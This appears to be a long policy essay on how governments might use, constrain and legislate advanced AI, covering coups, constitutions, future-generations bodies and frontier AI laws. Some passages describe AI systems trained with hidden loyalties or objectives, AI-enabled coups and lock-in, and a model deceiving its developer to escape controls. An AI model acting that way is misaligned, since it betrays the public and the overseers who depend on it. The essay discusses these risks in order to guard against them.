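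Officials' everyday decisions could change first. Officials overlook many small offences because they lack the time to pursue them, but cameras linked to AI could report every one. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Bullock and his co-authors warn that enforcing every law this strictly could be oppressive, though it might also force legislatures to repeal bad ones. AI could make other decisions fairer. The American tax service uses simple software that singles out people who claim a credit for low earners, because their returns are easy to check automatically. This is partly why the service audits black single mothers so often. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

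AGI would also change how agencies work, since a few managers could supervise AI agents that did most of the desk work. A minister could then alter how an agency treats millions of people by changing one system, without persuading thousands of staff. Elections might matter less if governments used AI to consult millions of citizens between votes. Bullock and colleagues hope such consultation would make governments more responsive, but a government that ran it would also choose the questions and summarise the answers.

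If a state refused to use AI, criminals could still use it to hide money or invent identities faster than officials learned to catch them. But a government that adopts AI also needs procedures for acting on the results. In one field trial, a model flagged fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, yet the tax department was slow to act because it had no procedure for following up. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, therefore wants governments to adopt AI but to have a human official formally approve high-stakes decisions. That seems right, though an official who has to approve a thousand decisions a day will provide little oversight.

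### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

The Moscow coup of 1991 failed partly because officers balked. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help plotters avoid that risk. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models, which might pass it on to later models they helped build. Or a few senior people could keep for themselves a system better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. According to the paper's summary, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and even an established democracy could fall to them.

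If a plot needs 50 officers and each has a 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, the chance that none does is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real plotters choose people they trust and one refusal can encourage others. The danger also depends on armies giving machines work that people still mostly do.

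A regime that took power this way might be very hard to remove. Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, chose Prince Juan Carlos to continue his regime and oversaw his education. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped to dismantle the dictatorship, and Spain held free elections in 1977. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI successors could keep to a founder's aims. A regime could store a detailed record of those aims, keep many copies of the systems that enforced them, and check each new system against the old ones. They think such a regime could last for millions of years if no outside power interfered.

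Hobbes's artificial eternity would then no longer depend on finding a suitable heir. Nobody can test a forecast of millions of years, and this one depends on developers learning to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend. But entrenchment for even a century would be bad enough, and it would require much less advanced technology.

### Limits on the government's own AI

A legislature could require its own approval before police or soldiers use a new kind of AI. Since 2022, California has similarly required local police to get an elected body's approval for military equipment. That November, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases. They reversed the decision a week later after protests. Those protests might never have happened if the police could have adopted the policy on their own.

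Presidents have found ways around similar rules for war. Under a 1973 law, an American president must end a military operation after about 60 days unless Congress approves it. Barack Obama kept bombing Libya past the deadline in 2011, arguing that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". A future president could argue similarly about the word "autonomous". An approval that lapses unless the legislature renews it is harder to evade, especially if funding lapses with it. The American Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time.

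Control could also be divided among several bodies. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one company or official can turn all of it against the public. Whether this helps depends on how the systems are combined. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of selling a system with a hidden loyalty. If a drone strike needs all three systems to agree, the chance that all three have hidden loyalties is 0.1%. But if any one of them can launch a strike on its own, the chance that at least one has a hidden loyalty is 27%. These figures assume that the suppliers are independent, which they would not be if all three built on the same underlying model.

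Inspectors could look for hidden loyalties before a government relied on an AI system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A real plotter might hide a loyalty better than these researchers did, but the result is still a good reason to give inspectors a legal right to see more than customers can.

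Inspectors also need protection from the people they inspect. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate American departments from within. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them.

Courts have sometimes stopped a government from using software against its citizens. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine people's tax, benefit and housing records and predict who might commit welfare fraud. A court in The Hague ended its use in 2020, ruling that it violated the right to privacy and that the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check how it worked. But a court can do this only after someone sues, and people are unlikely to sue over a system they have never heard of.

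In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three other lawyers argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when the agents work for governments. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it obeys its boss regardless of the law. An agent's refusal would prevent harm that courts usually address only afterward.

Deciding what the law requires is difficult. An AI agent that refused whenever lawyers disagreed would bring a ministry to a halt. If it accepted the government's legal opinions, it would obey whoever wrote them. Some laws are also unjust. East German officials read their law as permitting border guards to shoot people fleeing over the Berlin Wall, and an agent that followed that reading would have shot them.

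### Why some constitutions hold

James Madison, a principal drafter of the American Constitution, doubted that written limits alone could restrain anyone. In 1788 he called them "parchment barriers", having watched legislatures in Virginia and Pennsylvania take over powers that their states' constitutions gave to other branches. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, but over the next two years the secret police shot nearly 700,000 people. Madison's remedy was to give each branch the means and the motive to resist the others.

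The American political scientist Barry Weingast looked instead at what citizens can do. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), he modelled a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can rob one group and stay in power as long as the other does not join in resisting him. These illustrative payoffs show why the second group may stand aside:

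| | Ruler | Group he robs | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| He respects both groups' rights | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| He robs one and nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Only the group he robs resists | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Both groups resist and win | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Both groups resist and lose | 8 | 1 | 7 |

If the groups meet the ruler only once, the other group stays out, because it would lose a point by resisting and gain nothing. It has a reason to help if the ruler might rob it next. It would lose 6 points if robbed, so it gains by joining a resistance that is sure to win if it thinks its chance of being robbed next is more than one in six.

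Each group will take the risk only if it expects the other to do the same, so they need to agree on what counts as a breach. Weingast thinks a constitution helps them agree. If a ruler ignores a fixed election date or a term limit, everyone can see at the same moment that the ruler has gone too far. Vague rules work much less well. A Pentagon directive of 2012 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a government's supporters could argue almost indefinitely about what is appropriate. People could much more easily unite to defend a rule that no machine may fire on a person in the country's own streets.

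South Korea came close to Weingast's model in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Crowds gathered, members climbed over fences to reach the chamber, and 190 of them voted unanimously to demand that he lift it. Yoon did so about six hours after his declaration. Many of the soldiers he had sent were reluctant to use force, which also mattered. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the building and that he had not obeyed.

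### If machines carry out the orders

The table can show what happens when machines replace soldiers like these. Let *s* be the chance that the two groups win if they resist together. A ruler who robs one group expects 8(1 − *s*), compared with 2 if he respects its rights, so he respects them only if *s* is above three quarters. The group he robs expects 7*s* + (1 − *s*) from joint resistance and 2 from submission, so if the other group joins it, it fights whenever *s* is above one sixth.

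This leaves a wide range in which the ruler breaks the constitution and people resist him anyway. If automation cut *s* from 90% to 50%, a country could go from peaceful respect for the constitution to something like civil war. The other group would also be harder to persuade, since at 50% it gains from helping only if it thinks its chance of being robbed next is more than one in three. If *s* fell below one sixth, even the victims would be better off submitting, however clearly the constitution defines a breach.

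Citizens would keep some leverage, because they could still strike wherever the economy needed their work, and a ruler would need some people to run his data centres. But a constitution would protect them far better if its safeguards were in place before *s* fell. It could reserve some posts for humans, such as commanding troops at home or guarding the legislature, while the people who hold those posts can still insist on it.

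Law-following AI could partly serve the same purpose, because machines that refused illegal orders would keep *s* high even without human soldiers. This depends on who can retrain them. A president who could do so alone could make them obey illegal orders shortly before a coup. Changes to such systems should therefore require the consent of several bodies, and inspectors should be able to confirm that nobody has secretly built others.

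### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the American Defense Department and Anthropic tested how well contracts and courts can limit a government's use of AI. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used versions of Claude for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

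In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If the company is right about the law, a promise to act lawfully protects people less than it seems to. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) points out that Anthropic's terms would also have kept a person in the "kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to a lethal strike.

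On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he might label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires. He was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to the country and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

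The department had a reasonable complaint. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital system. Many people who fear autonomous weapons would also prefer that elected politicians, not a company, decide how a country fights. But the department could have addressed this concern by buying another model. Judge Rita Lin made that point in March when she temporarily blocked the government's measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

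Lin gave her full ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, produced after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The department had also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur.

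A month later, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second supply chain label, which Hegseth had imposed under a different statute. The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate it (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Two of the three judges decided that Hegseth did not need to show bad intent, while the third would have required malice. The majority asked only whether his decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

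The majority also saw no link between the label and Anthropic's public criticism, and excused the lack of a prior hearing partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that a government could use such a broad reading against other suppliers, perhaps even a logistics company that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone. The worry is fair, because if courts defer most during emergencies, their review will be weakest when a government is most likely to misuse AI.

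On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request in November, and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the department may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban.

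Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But a contract limits only one company's products, and the Pentagon can look for a supplier that demands fewer restrictions. A statute would apply to every model the Pentagon used, and Congress would have to defend the limits to voters.

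## Can a constitution protect people not yet born?

If Congress sets weak limits on military AI, people born in 2060 may live with the results for longer than anyone now voting, but unlike today's voters, they can't punish Congress for it. Several countries have tried to make the state plan further ahead by creating future-generations institutions, which are public bodies or legal rules meant to protect people who will live later. Most deal mainly with the environment, but their record gives some idea of what similar institutions could do about AI.

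### Future generations in constitutional texts

Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, examined every national written constitution, past and present. In a 2022 summary for the legal site Verfassungsblog, they report that in 2021 the constitutions of 81 of 196 countries (41%) mentioned future generations. Before 1990, most of these mentions were in preambles, near words such as "liberty" and "posterity". Since then, drafters have put more of them in the main text, usually as a state duty to look after the environment, natural resources or public finances.

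Many of these clauses come from Africa and the former communist countries, whose governments were writing new constitutions and wanted to show commitment to the international community. Clauses adopted for that reason may have little effect at home. In *Future Generations in Constitutional Law*, Fuente Bravo (2020) found many mentions of future generations among the member states of the Council of Europe but called the practice "almost non-existent". One difficulty is that future generations cannot go to court to enforce these clauses.

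Living people can sue instead, with mixed results. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the constitution's environmental article, which mentions future generations, has legal force. But it set a very high threshold for striking down parliament's decisions, and let oil licences in the Barents Sea stand. Colombia's Supreme Court went much further in 2018, ordering the government to adopt an "intergenerational pact" against deforestation in the Amazon, as IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations* recounts. A year later the young plaintiffs complained that the government had not complied.

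### The German climate ruling

The most developed legal argument for protecting the future comes from a German case. Since 1994, Article 20a of Germany's constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility for future generations. In *Neubauer* (2021), a group that included very young people challenged a climate law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. The law contained almost no provisions for the years after that.

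The complainants won because of the burden the law would place on their freedom after 2030, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). They lost on most other points. The judges did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect life and health, or that the 2030 target itself breached Article 20a.

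The court reasoned that Article 20a obliges Germany to reach climate neutrality, so the country can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide from now on. Almost everything people do still causes emissions. If the country used up most of its allowance by 2030, a later government would have to cut emissions very fast, and could do so only by restricting nearly every kind of freedom. A law that permits emissions now therefore limits freedom later. The legislature has to justify that limit now, and may not let one generation use up most of the allowance while making only small cuts and leave drastic cuts to the next.

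Delaying emissions cuts leaves a country much less time to make them. Suppose a country can emit only 100 more units and currently emits 10 a year. If it starts cutting now, it can reduce emissions to zero in a straight line over twenty years. If it keeps emitting 10 units a year for nine years, it has 10 units left and must make the same cut in two years.

The court called fundamental rights "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", but it did not give rights to the unborn. It protected the later lives of people already alive, and it refused to hear two environmental associations that wanted to sue as "advocates of nature". The ruling therefore extends the law's planning horizon to roughly the lifetime of the youngest plaintiff, which is far longer than a minister's time in office but much shorter than the future some advocates have in mind.

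The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to plan for the years after 2030. Within months, the legislature raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2024, however, a new majority dropped the binding annual limits for individual sectors such as transport. The ruling required the state to plan, but politicians still decided how strictly the plan would bind them.

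Lawyers have begun to apply this reasoning to technology. *The Protection of Future Generations in Digital Constitutionalism* (2025) argues that the German ruling and a recent opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have made justice between generations part of the structure of fundamental rights. The parallel with AI is fairly close in some cases. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released, and a state that replaced its soldiers with machines might leave later citizens unable to resist it. The German court also held that when the science is uncertain, the legislature must consider mere indications of serious or irreversible harm if they are reliable enough.

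But Article 20a covers the natural foundations of life, and Germany has no similar article on technology. AI also has no equivalent of a carbon budget that judges could use to measure how much freedom a law is using up. Even with a carbon budget, the court thought the estimate too uncertain to serve as an exact limit and left the legislature some leeway. A court would probably leave it more leeway on AI.

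### Commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Courts usually have to wait for someone to sue, but a commissioner for future generations can intervene while a government is still drafting a law. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created such a post in 2001 and appointed a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in every field except defence and foreign affairs. He had no veto, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion, and the threat of delay gave him some influence. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Members had complained about its cost and interference in their work.

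Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He investigated complaints and could challenge official decisions that threatened the environment. Two years later the Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution on its own. From 2012 that constitution merged the post into a general ombudsman's office, where a deputy now does the work. Araujo and Koessler describe the deputy's role as weaker, though the deputy can still investigate, propose laws and intervene in lawsuits.

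Hungary's new constitution did keep a duty to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on it to block a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill conclude from the experience of Israel and Hungary that bodies with vetoes or similar powers are currently "too partisan to survive an election cycle". They therefore recommend starting with bodies that only advise. Yet Shoham had no veto, and advisory bodies can also be shut down. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

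Wales has a weaker commissioner but a broader law. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their work, and they must publish replies to any recommendations. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a relief road for the M4 motorway, costed at about £1.4 billion, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. Her opposition may have helped, but the first minister also cited the cost, which might have been enough to stop the road anyway.

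The Welsh law is hard to enforce in court. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to hear a challenge brought under the Act to a school closure, describing the Act's duties as deliberately vague and aspirational. A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found in 2021 that short-term funding was making it harder for public bodies to plan ahead. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales concluded that the Act had made some difference but was not producing the system-wide change it was meant to bring.

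A weak body can achieve more than a strong one if it lasts much longer, even though critics can fairly say that politicians ignore weak bodies and abolish strong ones. An office that improves one decision a year for thirty years improves thirty decisions, while one that improves four a year but closes after five years improves twenty. The Welsh Act also spreads the duty across dozens of public bodies and requires the auditor to examine each at least once every five years. Another Senedd committee opened a new review of the Act in 2025. A hostile government would find these duties and checks harder to remove quietly than a single commissioner.

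### A committee or a whole chamber for the future

Finland put its future-generations institution inside parliament. The Committee for the Future began as a temporary body in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its seventeen members are ordinary MPs. Once a term, the government submits a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Because the committee rarely handles bills, its effect on legislation is hard to see. Its small role in lawmaking may also be why it has survived, since ministers have little reason to abolish it.

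Finland's committee took an early interest in AI. In 2018 it published a study of 100 technologies that might transform society over the next two decades, and in 2021 it questioned GPT-3, an early language model, at a hearing. The United Nations' 2024 Declaration on Future Generations commits members to use new technologies well and reduce their risks. Studies and hearings can warn a government early, but neither Finland's committee nor the Welsh commissioner can inspect a frontier developer's models or stop their release.

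John and MacAskill want governments to go further. They trace short-termism to missing information, weak motivation and institutions that reward quick results, and propose four reforms to address these causes. The first is a set of research institutes inside government, which would choose their own subjects and publish regular reports on long-term trends. Professional associations could pick the researchers, and the legislature might have to reply to their findings. For AI, such an institute could brief legislators before developers' lobbyists do on what models released over the next few years might be able to do.

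John and MacAskill also propose a permanent "futures assembly", a citizens' assembly that would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Its 50 to 250 members would be chosen by lot to study questions, deliberate and make recommendations. They would serve for about two years on salaries like those of legislators, without needing to win elections or raise campaign money. When John and MacAskill wrote, no government had tried a permanent assembly of this sort.

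Their third reform would require a posterity impact statement for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. A government that wanted AI to decide welfare claims would have to explain in advance how later citizens could reverse the change. Legislators who produced a bad statement could face only embarrassment, or they could be required to insure against the damage they expected a bill to do. A similar British bill, which never became law, would have made public bodies assess effects on people at least 25 years ahead.

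John and MacAskill would set no end date for these assessments and give later benefits the same weight as present ones. This is morally appealing but gives guesswork too much influence. Suppose a policy costs $1 million now and somebody claims that it will produce benefits worth $1,000 a year for 10,000 years. The claimed benefits add up to ten times the cost, though nobody could check them. A fixed period of 25 or 50 years would leave out much of the future but be much harder to manipulate.

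The last and boldest proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be ordinary citizens chosen by lot, perhaps alongside some experts, and no bill could become law without the consent of both houses. Members would pursue measurable long-term goals, and their pensions would be set decades later according to how well they had done. If a later upper house judged their performance, its members would know that their own successors would judge them in turn, which could lead members of each house to care about what happens after they die.

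This chain depends on every later house judging fairly. If a new house judged the last one every thirty years, with an 80% chance of judging fairly each time, the chance that all five judgements over 150 years would be fair is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A house might also reward predecessors who shared its politics. John and MacAskill call the proposal speculative and say it would need a stronger long-term culture than any modern nation has. A chamber that could block every law would also have much more power than Shoham, whom the Knesset would not replace.

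### Protecting the power to decide

Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, would give future people's representatives a narrower job. In *Representing future generations*, Thompson (2010) points out that nobody can know whether people a century from now will want national parks, but they will need some way to decide such things together. He therefore wants living citizens to act as trustees of the democratic process, which he calls democratic trusteeship. At a minimum, they should leave their successors as much capacity for collective decisions as they have. A more demanding version would have them increase that capacity as far as they can without reducing their own.

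Thompson's approach also avoids what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A large change in policy alters who meets whom and therefore who is born. Somebody living in 2150 may owe their existence to a reckless energy policy, so it is hard to say that the policy made that person worse off. Thompson's principle requires only that whoever is alive can control their government, so it does not depend on harm to particular people.

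Thompson did not write about AI, but his principle fits it well, because gradual disempowerment would take away the capacity he wants to protect. A trustee who followed his principle would only need to ask whether people in 2100 could still change the rules for AI and dismiss the officials who use it, without knowing what those people will want from it.

Thompson rejects reserved seats in parliament for representatives of the future, because such seats have no real voters behind them. One proposal, for example, would give members of environmental groups a second vote, which is unfair to everyone else. He prefers something like the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who stood apart from ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect the plebeians. A modern commission or citizens' assembly could temporarily suspend a law that seriously threatened future citizens' control, and a court would then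 decide whether the challenge was sound.

Thompson's trustees could also demand impact statements and make governments publish a yearly "democratic balance sheet" of control gained and lost. It could usefully include the number of police and army posts in which machines had replaced people. Thompson offers these powers as "speculative gestures", and they would need testing. Still, a government could produce the balance sheet with few new powers, and citizens could check much of it.

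### Ruling for the unborn and by the dead

People who do not yet exist cannot give anyone a mandate. They also cannot object to a commissioner who claims to speak for them but may only be giving personal opinions. *Who should represent future generations in climate planning* (2022) argues that living people can still choose representatives by criteria that future generations could hypothetically accept. This helps exclude people with an obvious stake in the outcome, such as an AI developer's shareholders, but living people still have to guess what future generations would accept.

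A better reply is to claim less on behalf of the unborn. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues that constitutions can protect the conditions later people will live in by placing duties on the state, without giving rights to people who do not exist. If a commissioner can only delay a decision or demand reasons for it, the missing mandate matters much less, because elected politicians still decide. The missing mandate would matter a great deal for John and MacAskill's upper house, which could overrule elected politicians. Tremmel (2021) adds in *The Four-Branches Model of Government* that offices for future generations should differ from country to country because political traditions differ.

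Living people can also object to rules they inherit. Jefferson wrote to Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but must not burden the next. He thought laws should expire after nineteen years, because by then most of the people who had made them would be dead and the laws would rest on force. People in 2100 could make the same objection to a rule adopted today to protect them.

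Madison replied in February 1790 that some debts pay for benefits that later generations enjoy, such as American independence. He also feared that laws with a fixed expiry date would make property insecure and lead to violent struggles when they lapsed. He argued that people tacitly accept an old law when they leave it in force. This argument is weak when a constitution makes the law very hard to repeal, since people may dislike it but lack the votes to change it.

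Thompson's principle offers a partial solution, because it accepts only constraints that help later majorities make competent decisions of their own. A ban on machines that fire on citizens would pass this test, since it helps preserve people's ability to remove a government. A constitutional limit on the computing power used in a training run would fit the principle poorly, because better algorithms could make the number useless within a few years and changing it would still require a special majority.

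### Brain data in Chile and AI in Greece

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to deal with a new technology. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires the legislature to give special protection to brain activity and the information it yields. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity. Emotiv stored his data on its servers, and he could not export the records without paying for a licence.

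Girardi sued, and in August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The amendment worked within two years because it named something specific, a living person could sue over it, and the court could order a simple remedy. But this was an easy test, because it concerned one man's data and a small foreign company. A ruling against the army's use of AI would meet far more resistance.

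In Mexico, legislators have proposed a constitutional amendment giving the federal Congress the power to pass a general law on AI. Greece is considering a statement of principle instead. Its proposed Article 5B reads, in part, "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society," according to AP's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026). Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented the changes as a way to look after the world today's children will live in. Another proposal would have the state consider justice between generations when it designs policy.

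The Greek parliament backed Article 5B, the AI clause, in September 2026 by 161 votes to 95, with 37 members voting "present" (Newsbeast, *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*, 2026). *Greece is revising its constitution* (Mareta, 2026) explains that none of the proposed changes reached 180 votes, so each will need at least 180 out of 300 in the next parliament. The AI clause could reach 180, since it would have had 198 votes if everyone who voted "present" had supported it. The Greek site MyPortal reports that the opposition party PASOK voted "present" on articles that it agrees need revising.

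The clause is a weak limit on government. It does not forbid any particular use of AI or create a body to check compliance. Most uses of AI promise some prosperity, so a government could defend almost anything it did, and citizens would struggle to agree on when it had broken the rule. But Germany's Article 20a is also vague, and judges gave it force 27 years after its adoption. Greek judges might do the same with Article 5B.

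Mareta mainly objects that the revision as a whole would write the governing party's programme into the constitution, including a permanent balanced budget. A party that loses the next election could then still bind the winner, a problem Jefferson would have recognised. The revision would also end permanent tenure for civil servants. The government says this would help fight corruption, but Mareta warns that it could expose officials to dismissal for their political beliefs. Officials who fear dismissal are less likely to refuse an improper order or report the misuse of an AI system, so the harm from this change could outweigh the benefit of Article 5B.

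## Can legislatures control advanced AI by law?

Greece's Article 5B would leave legislators to decide, by ordinary statute, who may inspect a model and what happens to a developer that hides an accident. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have already passed laws regulating developers of the most capable models. These laws can protect people only if regulators find out what developers are doing, and so far regulators have learned most of this from the developers themselves.

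### How a frontier AI law works

Legislators first have to choose which developers to cover. Most base this on the computation used to train a model, because a developer can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

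Such thresholds go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25, and the new model would be covered by Europe's law but not California's. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

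Somebody has to check these disclosures. California's SB 53 as first passed required no outside audit, but in September 2026 the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent verification and AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. In Europe, developers must already have outside experts test very capable models. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

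Auditors may go easy on a client they want to keep. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have made large AI developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Licensing helps because auditors can lose their licences, but having the regulator assign the auditor and charge the developer for the audit would help more.

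The laws differ most in what a developer risks by breaking them:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 5 days for a serious cyber breach, under a code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
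| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A fine deters a developer only if the developer expects it to cost more than the violation earns. If rushing a release would earn an extra $100 million and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion, which is just enough. A single fine in California or New York would be far too small, although a lawsuit or a scandal could cost the company much more. The AI Office can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company that depends on sales, this may be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

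Clear bans are easier to enforce than duties to manage risk. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. Victims can complain to the authorities or go straight to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Someone who finds such an image of herself knows that something is wrong, whereas people outside an AI company can't easily tell if the company has skipped a test of whether its model could help make biological weapons.

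### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 includes some of the same measures. It asks for internal controls and outside audits, but no official can fine a signatory for ignoring it. Regulators can still sue a company under American consumer law if it deceives the public about its own practices. The signatories' auditors are due by the end of December, before Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028, but the companies can keep the findings private.

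### How regulators learn of accidents

SB 53 as first passed defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach to California, since nobody was hurt and the agents were in a test.

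Australia depended on OpenAI for news of an attack on its own public services. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a breach at Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after a delay of at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed by then, but it would not have helped Australia much because the report would have gone to officials in New York. Frontier AI laws should also make developers notify the victim and the victim's government.

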